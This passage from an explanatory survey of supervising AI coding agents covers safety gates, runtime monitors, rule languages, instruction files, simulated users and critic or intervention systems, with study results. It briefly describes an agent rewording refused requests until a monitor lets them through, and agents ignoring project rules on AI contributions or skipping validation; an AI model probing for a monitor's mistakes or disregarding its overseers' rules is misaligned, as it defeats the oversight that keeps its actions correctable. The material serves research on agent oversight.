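Some gates get around the limit by testing an action's likely effects before allowing it. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), a language model proposes target values for a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids in a chemical plant. The gate simulates the next thirty minutes under each proposal and checks the result against nine fixed constraints before the proposal takes effect. Anyone can reproduce the gate's decisions, but they are only as good as the simulation. The test copy of the web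 shop serves the same purpose when the agent tries the conversion script there first.

Monitors can also do more than halt. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, distinguish four kinds:

| Monitor | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Truncation | Halt the program |
| Suppression | Halt it, or drop single actions and let it continue |
| Insertion | Halt it, or add actions of its own |
| Edit | All of these |

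Suppose the agent must reopen the shop within ten steps of closing it for maintenance. A truncation monitor can halt the agent before an eleventh step, but the shop then stays closed, whereas an insertion monitor can reopen the shop. So edit monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, so that everything the outside world sees obeys the policy. It must also be transparent, preserving the meaning of runs that were already acceptable. Transparency is harder to achieve with an agent. An edit monitor might hold back a card charge until the matching order appears and then release both. But the agent may need the result of the charge before it can write the order, so the agent and the monitor would each wait for the other. Ligatti and colleagues note that interactive programs often cannot tolerate such delays. A monitor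 may also lack the password or other data needed for the action it should insert.

### Where the event record is not enough

These results assume that somebody has already said which sequences are acceptable. Ramadge and Wonham take this description as given and say they have not addressed how to produce it. Ligatti and colleagues warn that a monitor may fail if the policy depends on facts outside the sequence of actions.

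Whether the user meant an action depends on facts that may be missing from the records. Imagine two web shops in which an agent deletes the old transaction numbers. In one shop the bookkeeper still needs them, while in the other nobody does. If neither developer has mentioned bookkeeping, the requests, code and tool calls can be identical. A program that uses only these records will then reach the same verdict for both shops, so it will be wrong about one of them.

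There are often hints, such as an old email from the bookkeeper or a comment in the code. A language model can weigh hints that nobody listed beforehand, but it can weigh them wrongly. The guarantee then becomes two error rates. The miss rate is the share of actions that the program should have blocked but allowed, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted actions that it blocked.

A proof about the database gate would cover every sequence in the model, including those an attacker designs, whereas an error rate describes the tested cases and may change with a new agent or a different kind of work. Even if a program misses only 2% of forbidden actions, an agent that attempts fifty such actions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the errors are independent. They may well not be, because an agent that rewords a refused request until it passes is in effect searching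 for the program's mistakes.

### Rules, criteria and recorded interventions

There are three kinds of specification, which differ in who or what draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

| Kind | Example for the web shop | What draws the line | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule | Refuse every write to the live database | The person who writes the rule | A case that the author did not foresee |
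| Stated criterion | Refuse changes that could disrupt other people's work | A model that interprets the sentence | A misjudgement that may differ from case to case |
| Learned behaviour | Intervene where developers intervened in the past | Patterns in recorded sessions | A situation unlike those in the records, or one in which people made a mistake |

An explicit rule suits the live database because the command and its target are enough to determine whether the rule applies. The criterion about other people's work might protect the bookkeeper's numbers if the model sees some hint that they are someone else's. Nobody can prove that the criterion will work, but the developer can at least read it and reword it.

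Learned behaviour requires no written standard, which helps with preferences that people can't easily put into words. But it also copies people's habits, including superficial review. Prediction is also still weak, as the study of web browsing showed.

Explicit rules and model judgment can be combined. An explicit rule can determine when a model must judge, as in many deployed permission checkers, or a model can draft explicit rules for a person to approve.

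### A rule language for agents

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for explicit rules. A rule names a trigger, the conditions to check, and what to enforce if all of them are true. The ban on writing to the live database might look like this:

```
rule @protect_live_database
trigger DatabaseWrite
check is_live_database
enforce stop
end
```

Most of the difficulty in writing this rule is in `is_live_database`, a separate function that somebody has to write. Besides stopping the run, a rule can ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or report the violation to the model and let it plan a correction. In the paper's introductory example, an agent may transfer money to family members freely but must ask before paying anyone else.

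Of the six entries, the language covers input, trigger, verdicts and effects, but not authority or what happens when no verdict is given. Its formal definition allows two outcomes when the user is asked, either permitting the action or stopping the run, but a user asked at 3 a.m. may not answer.

The researchers wrote 25 rules by hand and tested them on 750 dangerous programming requests, 30 for each of 25 types of risk. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333. In 58 of the unflagged cases, the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. The rules caught 91% of the remaining cases. Checking the rules' conditions took less than three milliseconds, while an average run took about 25 seconds.

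The rules were tested on the same types of risk they were written for, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle new dangers. They also flagged some programs unnecessarily. The researchers inspected the 333 programs, judged 58 of them harmless, and would have let those run. For a simulated household robot, rules eliminated all hazardous actions in the test, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

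Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, write the rules. These caught 87% of the risky code in cases the model had not seen. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that should have protected critical configuration files but covered only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a rule against unsafe pouring that banned all pouring, even onto a houseplant. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes. A person can also spot them in an explicit rule before the run starts, which is harder when a model judges each case afresh.

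### How many written rules have a control behind them

Many developers put their rules in CLAUDE.md, a text file of instructions for Claude Code, but the model may fail to follow them. Claude Code also has built-in controls, such as permission rules that deny a command or require approval for it. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examines how many of the security rules in such files a built-in control could enforce without extra code.

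Yan collected 481 public files in August 2026 and extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must" or "never". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules. It then compared each rule with a list of Claude Code's controls. A match had to cover the whole rule, including the action, its target, any condition and any required approver. The model found a match for 144 of the 870 rules, or 16.6%.

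The share is much lower when corrected using human labels. Two security practitioners independently labelled 180 of the passages without seeing the model's answers, then settled their disagreements. After weighting the sample to represent all the passages, Yan found that only 35% of the model's matches were correct, which would leave about 50 of the 144. The model had also missed about a third of the security rules, so the true total is closer to 1,160 than to 870. Correcting both errors lowers the share to 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%).

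The overestimate was partly deliberate, because the model was told to count doubtful cases as matches. The result also depends on how a match is defined. One practitioner also applied a looser standard, which only required a control to reach the right command, file or web domain, and got 14.3%. Under the strict standard, the two practitioners agreed on 111 of the 115 rules that both considered relevant to security.

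The model's false matches involved four kinds of rules. Some rules depend on a condition, such as publishing a package only when cutting a release, whereas a permission rule applies to the command every time. Others concern content, such as "Never commit secrets", which would require a control that reads what the agent is committing. A third kind depends on meaning or on the state of the system, such as a rule that one part of a program may read a certain value but never change it. The last kind restricts the flow of data, such as a rule that only calls to a language model may leave the network.

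A rule's wording barely indicates whether a control exists. By the model's generous count, 23% of the rules with "never" had a control, compared with 19% of those with "do not". Neither the file nor Claude Code shows the developer which rules are only advice.

Yan measured whether a suitable control exists, not whether developers had switched it on or protected themselves in another way, such as with hooks. The search for signal words found only about two thirds of the security rules in a sample of complete files. Most of the rules came from recent, little-known projects.

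A rule with no matching built-in control may still be programmable. The model sorted the unmatched rules by what they would need. It labelled 446 of the 870 rules as checkable with extra code, such as a scanner for secrets, 181 as needing case-by-case judgement, and 99 as depending on information that Claude Code cannot access. Nobody checked these labels, and the same model had greatly overestimated the number of matches, so they are only a rough indication that ordinary programming could cover many of the unmatched rules.

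## Steering: stating what the person wants

A harness can enforce a rule only after somebody has written it. People supply these rules by steering, but they often can't finish doing so in advance because they discover part of what they want by looking at what the agent produces. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues note in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) that developers tend to open a session with a short, vague request and revise it when they review the changes.

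In one SWE-chat session, a user wants to restructure a database. The user asks for one table, then a second, a third and a fourth, and then explains how to link them. Only the sixth message contains the general rule: "each nested json field should be extracted into its own table." If the user had sent that sentence first, most of the other messages would have been unnecessary. The record doesn't show whether the user knew the rule all along or noticed it as the tables took shape.

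### Requirements, preferences and changed goals

A steering message may state a requirement the person had from the start, a preference they formed on seeing the work, or a changed goal. A program could have supplied some of these but not others.

The web shop's developer needed the old transaction numbers at six o'clock as much as at eight, but forgot to mention them. A program can infer an unstated requirement like this if there are traces of it in, for instance, the code, an email or an earlier session. Agents already infer a good deal from code. Raghavendra and colleagues took 75 programming tasks with complete specifications and had a simulated user open each one with only a vague summary. A model then checked how many of the hidden requirements the agent's first plan covered. Plans from some of the best models covered more than 80%. On a task about importing authors into a library catalogue,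 GPT-5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored 19. Most scores fell when the model graded the first working code, partly because it had graded the plans leniently.

Suppose the new library opens the card form in a pop-up window, while the old one placed it in the page. The developer, who has never thought about this, tries the test shop and dislikes the pop-up. No record from six o'clock could contain that preference, because it didn't exist yet. A program might predict it from earlier complaints about pop-ups, but the developer might also have liked this one. It is safer for the agent to keep the choice easy to reverse, or to build both versions and let the developer decide in the morning.

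A person's goal changes when they learn or decide something new. If the agent finds that the new library can't handle gift cards, the developer may prefer to switch to another payment company. Someone who foresees the problem can write the response in advance ("if gift cards don't work, stop and leave the old library in place"). If the owner sells the shop at nine in the evening, a program that monitors only the run won't detect the sale, and even if it did, it would have no authority to choose a new goal.

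### Intents, criteria and conditions

The most detailed formal model of steering so far is SWE-WhatIf, which Kim and colleagues built to rerun recorded sessions with new agents. It replaces the user's recorded messages with an *intent model*. Each intent is an outcome or piece of information the user wanted, with criteria that define what would satisfy it. An intent may also have conditions, which describe what led the user to raise or drop it: another intent was satisfied, a situation arose, or the agent reported something new. One language-model agent drafts the intent model from the recording, a second looks for faults, and a third fixes them. Each criterion and condition must be based on something the user wrote or a result they accepted without objection.

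A small intent model for the attended version of the payment-library job might look like this. It leaves out the messages about the live database and the backup.

| Intent | Criteria | Raised when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Checkout works with the new library | (a) Customers can pay as before. (b) A purchase in yen costs the price shown | Opening request |
| 2. Refunds work with the new library | (a) Customers get back what they paid. (b) Work on refunds starts only after checkout passes its tests | Opening request |
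| 3. Bookkeeping can find the payments | The old transaction numbers stay next to the new ones | No condition |
| 4. The new version is live | The live shop runs the version that the developer tried out | Intents 1, 2 and 3 are satisfied |

Intent 3 has no condition because nothing in the conversation made the developer think of the bookkeeper. Intent 4 omits the call to the shop's owner, which happened outside the chat.

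If the developer had also objected to the pop-up, the intent model would list "the card form is in the page" among the criteria for checkout, as though it had been a requirement from the start. Kim and colleagues deliberately keep one intent and record its criteria in their final form when users refine an outcome without having learned a new fact. An intent model therefore doesn't distinguish unstated requirements from preferences formed on seeing the work. It separately marks only a changed goal, by adding a condition for dropping the old intent when new information leads the user to replace a request. Only 6 of the 491 intents from 89 sessions had such a condition.

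During a replay, each intent is in one of six states:

- *Blocked*: its conditions are not yet met. Once they are, it becomes open.
- *Open*: the simulated user may now mention it. When a reply does so, it becomes raised.
- *Raised*: the simulated user has asked for it.
- *Satisfied*: the agent's work meets all its criteria.
- *Dropped*: a dropping condition has come true, so the intent no longer applies.
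- *Abandoned*: none of its criteria has changed for four agent turns in a row, so the simulated user gives up.

After each agent turn, the simulator takes three steps. In *assess*, a language model compares the agent's work with the criteria of the intents already raised and checks whether any written condition has come true. In *update*, ordinary code changes the states. A criterion can go back to unmet if the agent undoes its own work. In *respond*, a language model chooses from the open intents and those already raised that still have unmet criteria, then writes a message in the user's style. The style comes from a profile of the user's recorded messages, which includes traits such as their length and whether they say "please".

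Suppose a new agent gets the yen prices right and finishes checkout and refunds, but deletes the old transaction numbers. The assessment shows that all criteria of intents 1 and 2 are met, and the update marks both as satisfied. Intent 4 stays blocked, which leaves only intent 3 to express, so the simulated developer asks the agent to keep the old numbers, without mentioning yen.

Conditions also let a request depend on what the new agent does. In one recorded session, a review of the agent's patch suggested adding a short hint for users, and the user then asked for it. In two replays, the simulated user asked for the hint only in the one where the new agent's review suggested it.

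### Three simulated users compared

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the main alternative, follows the recording more closely. It gives the simulator a list of the user's later messages and the conditions for sending each one. After every agent turn, the simulator stays silent by default or asks a question, redirects the agent, adds a requirement or tells the agent to look at something external. The content and order of the messages come from the real user, but their timing adapts to the new agent.

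The simulator in SWE-Interact plays a terse senior developer who inspects the agent's files and reveals requirements one at a time. Raghavendra and colleagues modelled this persona on the most common type of user in SWE-chat rather than on a particular person.

Kim and colleagues ran all three on the same 89 sessions, along with a "goal-prompted" simulator that had the intents and criteria but only a plain instruction to reply as the user. In this comparison, SWE-Interact also used the intents from the intent model and could not inspect files, which it normally can.

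| Simulator | Similarity, single reply | Similarity, three replies | Win rate | Premature | Extra | Passive | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 26.3 | 24.8 | 55.1% | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-Interact | 35.0 | 31.4 | 50.6% | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 40.4 | 55.6% | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 44.9 | 66.3% | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

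For the similarity scores, each simulator received the recorded conversation up to a certain point and wrote the user's next reply, or the next three. A language model rated how well these matched the real replies in content and style, from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the average to a scale of 0 to 100, so a score of 53.2 is about 3.1 out of 5. SWE-WhatIf's lead over SWE-Together on single replies comes almost entirely from style, as their content scores were 49.5 and 49.0. Over three replies, even the goal-prompted simulator nearly matched SWE-WhatIf on content (42.2 against 42.7). Content matters far more than tone for a supervisor program, so the overall scores overstate how much the intent model would help it.

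The win rate measures whether a simulator reacts to what the agent does. For each session, one agent had instructions to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and another had instructions to avoid them. A faithful simulated user should give the second agent an easier time. The score for each replay was

*s* × (*n*_real + 1) / (*n*_sim + 1),

where *s* is the percentage of the user's goals that the agent met, and *n*_real and *n*_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and the simulated user sent after the opening request. An agent that met 80% of the goals after seven messages, where the real user had sent five, would score 80 × 6/8 = 60. With SWE-WhatIf, the agent that avoided the objectionable actions came out ahead in 52 sessions and behind in 23, with 14 ties. None of the other simulators produced a win rate distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

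The last four columns give the share of replays with at least one error of each kind. In a *premature* message, the simulator asks for something before the real user did, and in an *extra* message, it asks for work the real user never requested. In a *passive* message, it lets the agent carry on where the real user had stepped in. In an *omitted* error, it leaves out a request that still applies. SWE-Together was passive in almost every replay because its script often had nothing suitable when the agent took a different path. SWE-WhatIf avoided this but asked for extra work, such as another round of checks, in about half of its replays. A language model assigned these labels, and its agreement with a researcher on a sample was good but far from perfect (Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is full agreement).

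### How far simulated users depart from real ones

Simulated users can sound convincing without intervening at the right moments. Wu and colleagues showed four people pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with SWE-Together's simulator, and asked which was real. They picked the simulated session as the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Kim and colleagues found the same simulator passive in 96% of replays, and a language model given a similar test on whole sessions told it apart from the real user almost every time. Kim and colleagues also had 16 people read replays of their own sessions. They marked 49% of SWE-WhatIf's messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly so and 13% as not like them. Three complained that the simulator kept insisting on something they would have let go.

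The largest comparison with real people is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which 451 people and 31 language models played airline or shop customers in 165 customer-service tasks. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and judgment, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The models were too cooperative. They volunteered more details than people did and rarely lost patience, and GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer, but in up to 77.8% when models did. In a small trial, describing these differences in one simulator's prompt made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall score.

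*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on similar shop tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Zhou and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to coding, where users have different habits. Their participants were also acting out somebody else's wishes, so even the human data contain little real steering.

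### From a simulator to a supervisor

SWE-WhatIf builds its intent model from a finished session, so its simulated user would be poorly suited to supervising a real agent at night. The shop's model includes the bookkeeper only because the developer had already mentioned the bookkeeper. At six o'clock, the agents that build the model would have had only one message to work from.

The model's form is still useful. Of the 230 conditions Kim and colleagues counted, 137 require only that another intent be satisfied first, and a person who knows the order of the work can write those down in the evening. The other 93 depend on a situation or on something the agent reports. People can anticipate some of these, like the gift cards, but surely not all.

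A good simulator also isn't necessarily a good supervisor, because a simulator should reproduce the user's lapses of memory. Raising the bookkeeper's numbers in the first reply is premature for a simulator, but a supervisor that did so at six o'clock would save two hours of work. Extra checks are also errors in a replay, but they could be worthwhile at night.

Other features would be dangerous in a supervisor. The simulated user reacts only to what the recorded user reacted to. If a new agent emailed every customer about the change of library, the simulated developer would have no basis for objecting. SWE-WhatIf also treats silence as acceptance, although users may have missed a fault. Its simulated user gives up on an intent after four turns without progress. Giving up on refunds at 2 a.m. might be sensible, but a supervisor would have to tell somebody and keep the new version from going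 live.

The sessions behind these tests are also among the easier ones to specify. Wu and colleagues turned only 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into tasks, because each task needed a clear goal and an outcome that a program could check. Of those 109 sessions, 65 make up most of the SWE-WhatIf test. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) adds that public collections of sessions do not represent one another, so patterns learned from one group of users may not hold for another.

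### What people can state before the run

It helps to state a requirement early if possible. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when Raghavendra and colleagues gave it the full specification at the start, but only 26.7% when a simulated user revealed the same requirements bit by bit. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Forgotten requirements made up about a third of the causes assigned to failed runs. Some of the gap is an artefact of the simulation, because in about 12% of cases the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement.

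People who open with a detailed request still steer the agent afterward. In the SWE-WhatIf replays, simulated users who began with detailed requests sent more follow-up messages than those who began with brief ones (7.7 versus 5.2 with Claude Opus 5.5), probably because their tasks were larger.

For requirements that apply to every task, developers use standing instruction files such as CLAUDE.md or its cross-vendor equivalent, AGENTS.md. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) shows that these files change what an agent does. In the experiment, the file told Claude Code to begin every function with a certain comment. Without the instruction, the comment never appeared in 1,669 functions, so its appearance in other runs was due to the file. Across 1,650 sessions, the file's length (25 or 500 lines), the instruction's position in it, and the presence of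 a contradictory second file had no detectable effect on compliance. Within a session, however, the odds of the comment fell by about 5.6% on average with each further function, though the decline was uneven and depended on the task. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, but it is a reason not to rely on an instruction file alone during a long overnight session.

Results from real projects are more mixed. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, wrote small programs to check whether changes made by agents followed the projects' instruction files. Of 2,053 instructions, agents always followed 54.4%, never followed 37.3% and sometimes followed the rest. These figures overstate how consistent the agents were, because 540 of the instructions applied to only one change and so could only count as always or never followed. The study also didn't test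 agents without the files, so they might have done some of the same things anyway. The programs couldn't check instructions like "run the linter", which leave no trace in the finished code.

Agents seem worst at following instructions to hold back. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects with rules about AI contributions. Some agents disclosed their involvement or verified their work when the rules required it, but none refused a task or handed it to a person. They opened the file with the rules in only 12 of 347 runs. When the rule was quoted to them, disclosure rates reached as high as 77%, but refusal rates stayed at zero for three agents and reached 10% for the fourth. The agents may have put the user's request above the project's rule.

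Studies so far have mostly not found that instruction files make agents more successful. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such a file. The files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and increased costs by up to 19%. The agents followed the instructions, running more tests and using the tools that the files named. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable gain in 288 runs with two agents, although the study was so small that it would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. In the failures that came closest to passing, the agents lacked skill rather than information. But when one file warned that the full test suite took over 20 minutes, Claude Code ran it less often.

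These results are weak evidence about steering, because both studies scored the work by testing whether the code functioned. A file that mentioned the bookkeeper would have kept the old transaction numbers in place if the agent had followed it, but it would not have helped the agent pass the shop's tests, which don't cover bookkeeping. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend instruction files for conventions and requirements that an agent can't find elsewhere in the project.

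Somebody still has to think of the bookkeeper before writing the file. *TOM-SWE* (2025) instead lets the agent consult the user's earlier sessions. Its benchmark pairs vague requests with simulated users who each have their own coding preferences, which the agent can look up in the session history. If the web shop's developer had complained in the spring about missing transaction numbers, an agent with access to that session could have kept them this time without being told. But the history would contain nothing about a pop-up the developer had never seen.

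## Correcting: finding errors and having them fixed

A correction takes four steps. Someone notices that the work falls short of a standard, decides whether the gap is worth an interruption, tells the agent something it can act on, and checks the fix. In the web shop, the developer noticed the yen error by buying a mug, judged it serious, and wrote a message that identified the wrong price and gave the right one. The developer would have had to buy another mug to confirm the fix.

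People often have to point out an agent's error before the agent fixes it. *AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of episodes in which a coding agent's work didn't match what the developer wanted. In 91.49% of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer had explicitly objected. Tang and colleagues found the episodes by looking for objections, so they would have missed most errors that agents caught on their own.

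### What can notice an error

A test compares the product with a written standard. It takes little effort to run and gives the same result every time, but it can't detect anything outside that standard, such as the shop's yen prices.

Other programs monitor the run instead of the product. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, which records a run as a graph of distinct actions and as a sequence of phases, such as finding a bug, changing the code and validating the change. Repeating an action creates a link back to an earlier point in the graph, stalling produces a long stretch of a single phase, and skipping validation leaves a phase out. LivePlan has rules for ten such patterns. Five of them, including submitting a change without validating it, cause the harness to withhold the action, and the others only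 add advice. Ordinary code detects all the patterns, and a language model writes advice only after a rule has fired.

These rules can't detect when an agent is working in an orderly way toward a wrong solution. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, ran LivePlan on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports with hidden tests that check whether the agent has fixed each bug. The agent failed 152 tasks, and no rule fired in 35 of them. In those 35, the agent had changed the wrong part of the code, introduced faulty logic or fixed only part of the bug.

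A separate critic model can detect such errors because it reads the code and the agent's reasoning, but it can also report errors that don't exist. In one run that Liu and colleagues describe, a critic commented every five steps. By step 10 the agent had opened the exact location of the bug, but the critic concluded that the agent hadn't found it and told the agent to keep exploring. The critic didn't suggest a change until after step 15. By then the agent had already decided to finish, and it submitted its work with the bug unfixed.

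The agent can also review its own work, but this is less reliable than it sounds. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reviews research that found models become less accurate when they try to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, mainly because they are poor at detecting their errors. They also tend to prefer text they wrote. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models overlook errors in their own output but correct the same errors in someone else's text. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. The measure counts only errors that the models had left in their own output, so it doesn't mean that models miss two thirds of all their mistakes.

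How a claim is labeled seems to affect whether a model rejects it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models explicitly rejected a wrong claim more often when it appeared under an external role than when the same wording appeared in their own reasoning. Telling the models to distrust themselves did not have this effect. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore recommends reviewing work in a separate session, where it arrives as if from outside.

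A fresh look is not enough if the reviewer knows no better than the agent. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) restored 223 failed runs to a point before the agent's first change to the code. Agents that continued from there solved 4.0% of the tasks, those prompted to reconsider their reasoning solved 5.8%, and those given a plan from a separate call to the same model solved 5.4%. Agents given a plan from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 35.4%. The agent's model, Qwen3-Coder, is fairly small, so the strongest current models may be better at reviewing themselves.

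### Deciding whether to intervene

Agents recover from many clumsy actions on their own, and an interruption can derail a run that was going well. HiSentinel, a system that Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, introduced in September, is meant to intervene only where this should help the agent complete the task. It is a small language model that reads each tool call before the harness executes it and gives one of three verdicts:

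- *Allow*: the harness executes the call.
- *Redirect*: the harness withholds the call. The agent receives a short description of the problem with a suggested correction, and proposes a new action.
- *Hard-pause*: the run stops until a person supplies missing information, a preference or an authorization.

In the web shop, a redirect could have stopped the edit that multiplied yen prices by a hundred. If the password for the test shop were missing, a hard-pause would be suitable. A redirect withholds an action because it probably won't work, while blocking one because it is unsafe or forbidden is called gating.

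The best evidence about an action is its result, but HiSentinel has to decide before the result exists. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained it on recorded runs, where the results are known.

First they built SWE-Intervene, a dataset of 6,923 moments just before an agent's action. About a third come from SWE-chat and the rest from two collections of agent runs. GPT-5.5 saw each proposed action and what happened afterward, then assigned a verdict. The researchers instructed it to consider whether the problem seriously threatened the task, whether the agent was already dealing with it, and what an intervention would have prevented. Because runs rarely contain moments that naturally call for a hard-pause, the researchers added moments from SWE-chat when an agent had asked the user a question, and removed the question and its answer.

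People then audited the 2,252 moments that GPT-5.5 had marked for intervention and rejected 570 of them, or 25.3%. In the most common rejected cases, the action was imperfect but recoverable, the agent was already fixing the problem, or the pause came before anyone needed the information. The audit concentrated on proposed interventions, so it was less likely to find errors that GPT-5.5 had wrongly let pass.

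The training uses two models. The teacher, with 30 billion parameters, sees the proposed action and the rest of the recorded run, and estimates whether an intervention was warranted. The student, which has 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters and later becomes HiSentinel, sees only the task, the history and the proposed action. In outline, the student minimises

*L* = *L*_label + λ · E[*m* · τ² · *D*(teacher ‖ student)]

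*L*_label is the penalty for departing from the verdicts in the dataset. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities for "allow" and "intervene" are from the teacher's. E is an average over the recorded moments, λ sets the weight of this second term, and τ smooths the probabilities. The switch *m* is 1 if the teacher is right and is more confident when given the outcome than without it, and 0 otherwise. The student therefore imitates the teacher only where hindsight has helped. The researchers trained the part that writes the feedback in a separate stage, and that part cannot change the verdicts.

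With the larger student monitoring Qwen3-Coder, the share of solved tasks rose from 30% to 44% on 50 SWE-bench tasks and from 23% to 33% on 100 tasks with important details missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger agent, gained 6 and 3 percentage points respectively. In these tests, a simulated user with the full task description answered the questions from hard-pauses, but an agent working at 3 a.m. would have no such user to ask.

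The 14-point gain comes from eight tasks that were solved only with HiSentinel and one that was solved only without it. If HiSentinel had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The researchers also tried reusing stored intermediate results to save computation, which should hardly have affected the results, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18 out of 50. HiSentinel probably helps, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

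The labels in SWE-Intervene are hindsight judgments, not measured effects of intervening. A recorded run can't show what would have happened if somebody had stopped the agent. Measuring that effect would require many reruns from the same moment, with and without the intervention. The ratings of HiSentinel's own 242 interventions in the 50-task test (109 beneficial, 106 neutral, 27 harmful) are also the researchers' judgments, based on the task and the run up to each intervention.

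The agent solved 34% of the 50 tasks when the researchers trained the student without the teacher, and 36% when the teacher couldn't see the outcome. Both versions raised fewer false alarms than the full system but missed more errors. An agent can sometimes recognise a needless objection and carry on, but an error the supervisor misses takes effect. This suggests that a supervisor meant to correct errors should lean toward speaking up, as long as its advice is good.

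### When to look

HiSentinel reads every action, but it is cheaper to have a critic comment every few steps. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to imitate Claude Opus 4.6. Every five or ten steps, the critic checks for twelve kinds of error and writes a sentence or two of advice on each one it finds. On 500 SWE-bench tasks, the share that each of six agents solved rose by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points with a critic. Each agent had solved fewer than 22% alone, so the benefit may be smaller for strong agents. Zhao and colleagues paired one of these critics with Qwen3-Coder, which solved 28% of their 50 tasks with the critic and 30% without one.

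The best interval between a critic's comments depends on how the run is going. *Cadence* divided 300 tasks by whether an agent had solved them alone, then reran them with a critic. Of the tasks it had failed alone, the agent solved 23.9% when the critic commented every three steps and 14.2% when it commented every fifteen. It solved at least 88% of the others again at every interval. Some of these changes are probably luck, since a second attempt can end differently even without a critic.

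The researchers' own system therefore adjusts the interval between checks. If the critic finds no problems or only minor ones, it adds advice and waits longer before the next check. If it finds a serious problem, it discards the proposed action, has the agent try again and returns to the shortest interval. With this schedule, one agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks than it did alone, and another solved 47 more.

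*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, also called Wink, that corrects the coding assistant used by thousands of developers at Meta. At fixed intervals, a language model reads the run so far while the agent continues working. The model checks for departures from the request, endless loops and repeated tool errors. These problems occurred in about 29% of some 43,000 recorded runs. If it finds one, the harness adds corrective instructions to the conversation without showing them to the developer. Because the agent doesn't wait for the check, the instructions sometimes arrive after it has recovered.

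Agents recovered in 90.9% of runs with a single intervention and in 79.1% of runs with several, as judged by a language model from the 15 steps after an intervention. "Recovered" only means that the agent stopped the particular misbehaviour and made progress, and the figures include agents that would have recovered without help. A 15-day experiment with Wink active for half of the traffic is more informative. With Wink, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it, and developers stepped in 4.2% less often per session. These effects are statistically significant but much smaller than the recovery rates suggest.

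PAUSE intervenes once, when the agent first tries to edit the project's source code, so no one has to judge when to step in. The harness blocks the edit, and a second model, the planner, reads the task and the agent's findings so far and writes a repair plan. The agent then continues with the plan. In 500 recorded runs, the first edit typically came 60% of the way through, after much investigation. PAUSE skips the first two steps of correction because it advises the agent whether or not anything is wrong.

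Patel and colleagues compared it with LivePlan and with SICA, in which an overseer model reviews the run on a schedule and decides whether to interject. All three used GPT-5.6 Sol to advise the same agent.

| Method | Solved, 500 Python tasks | Solved, 300 tasks in nine languages | Total cost of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 50.2% | 28.3% | – |
| LivePlan | 61.8% | 39.3% | $43 |
| PAUSE | 65.0% | 43.0% | $50 |
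| SICA | 67.6% | 44.3% | $391 |

PAUSE's lead over LivePlan and its deficit against SICA could both be due to chance, so the main difference is that SICA's frequent reviews use more resources. Exactly when the agent receives a plan may not matter much. When the researchers gave plans to 161 failed runs at four points, the agent recovered between 26.7% and 34.8% of them, and no other point differed significantly from the one PAUSE uses. The choice of planner made a much larger difference.

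The trigger can also fire too late, because it reacts only to the harness's editing tool. In one harness, the agent sometimes changed code with other commands first, and the gain there was only 6 points.

### What to tell the agent

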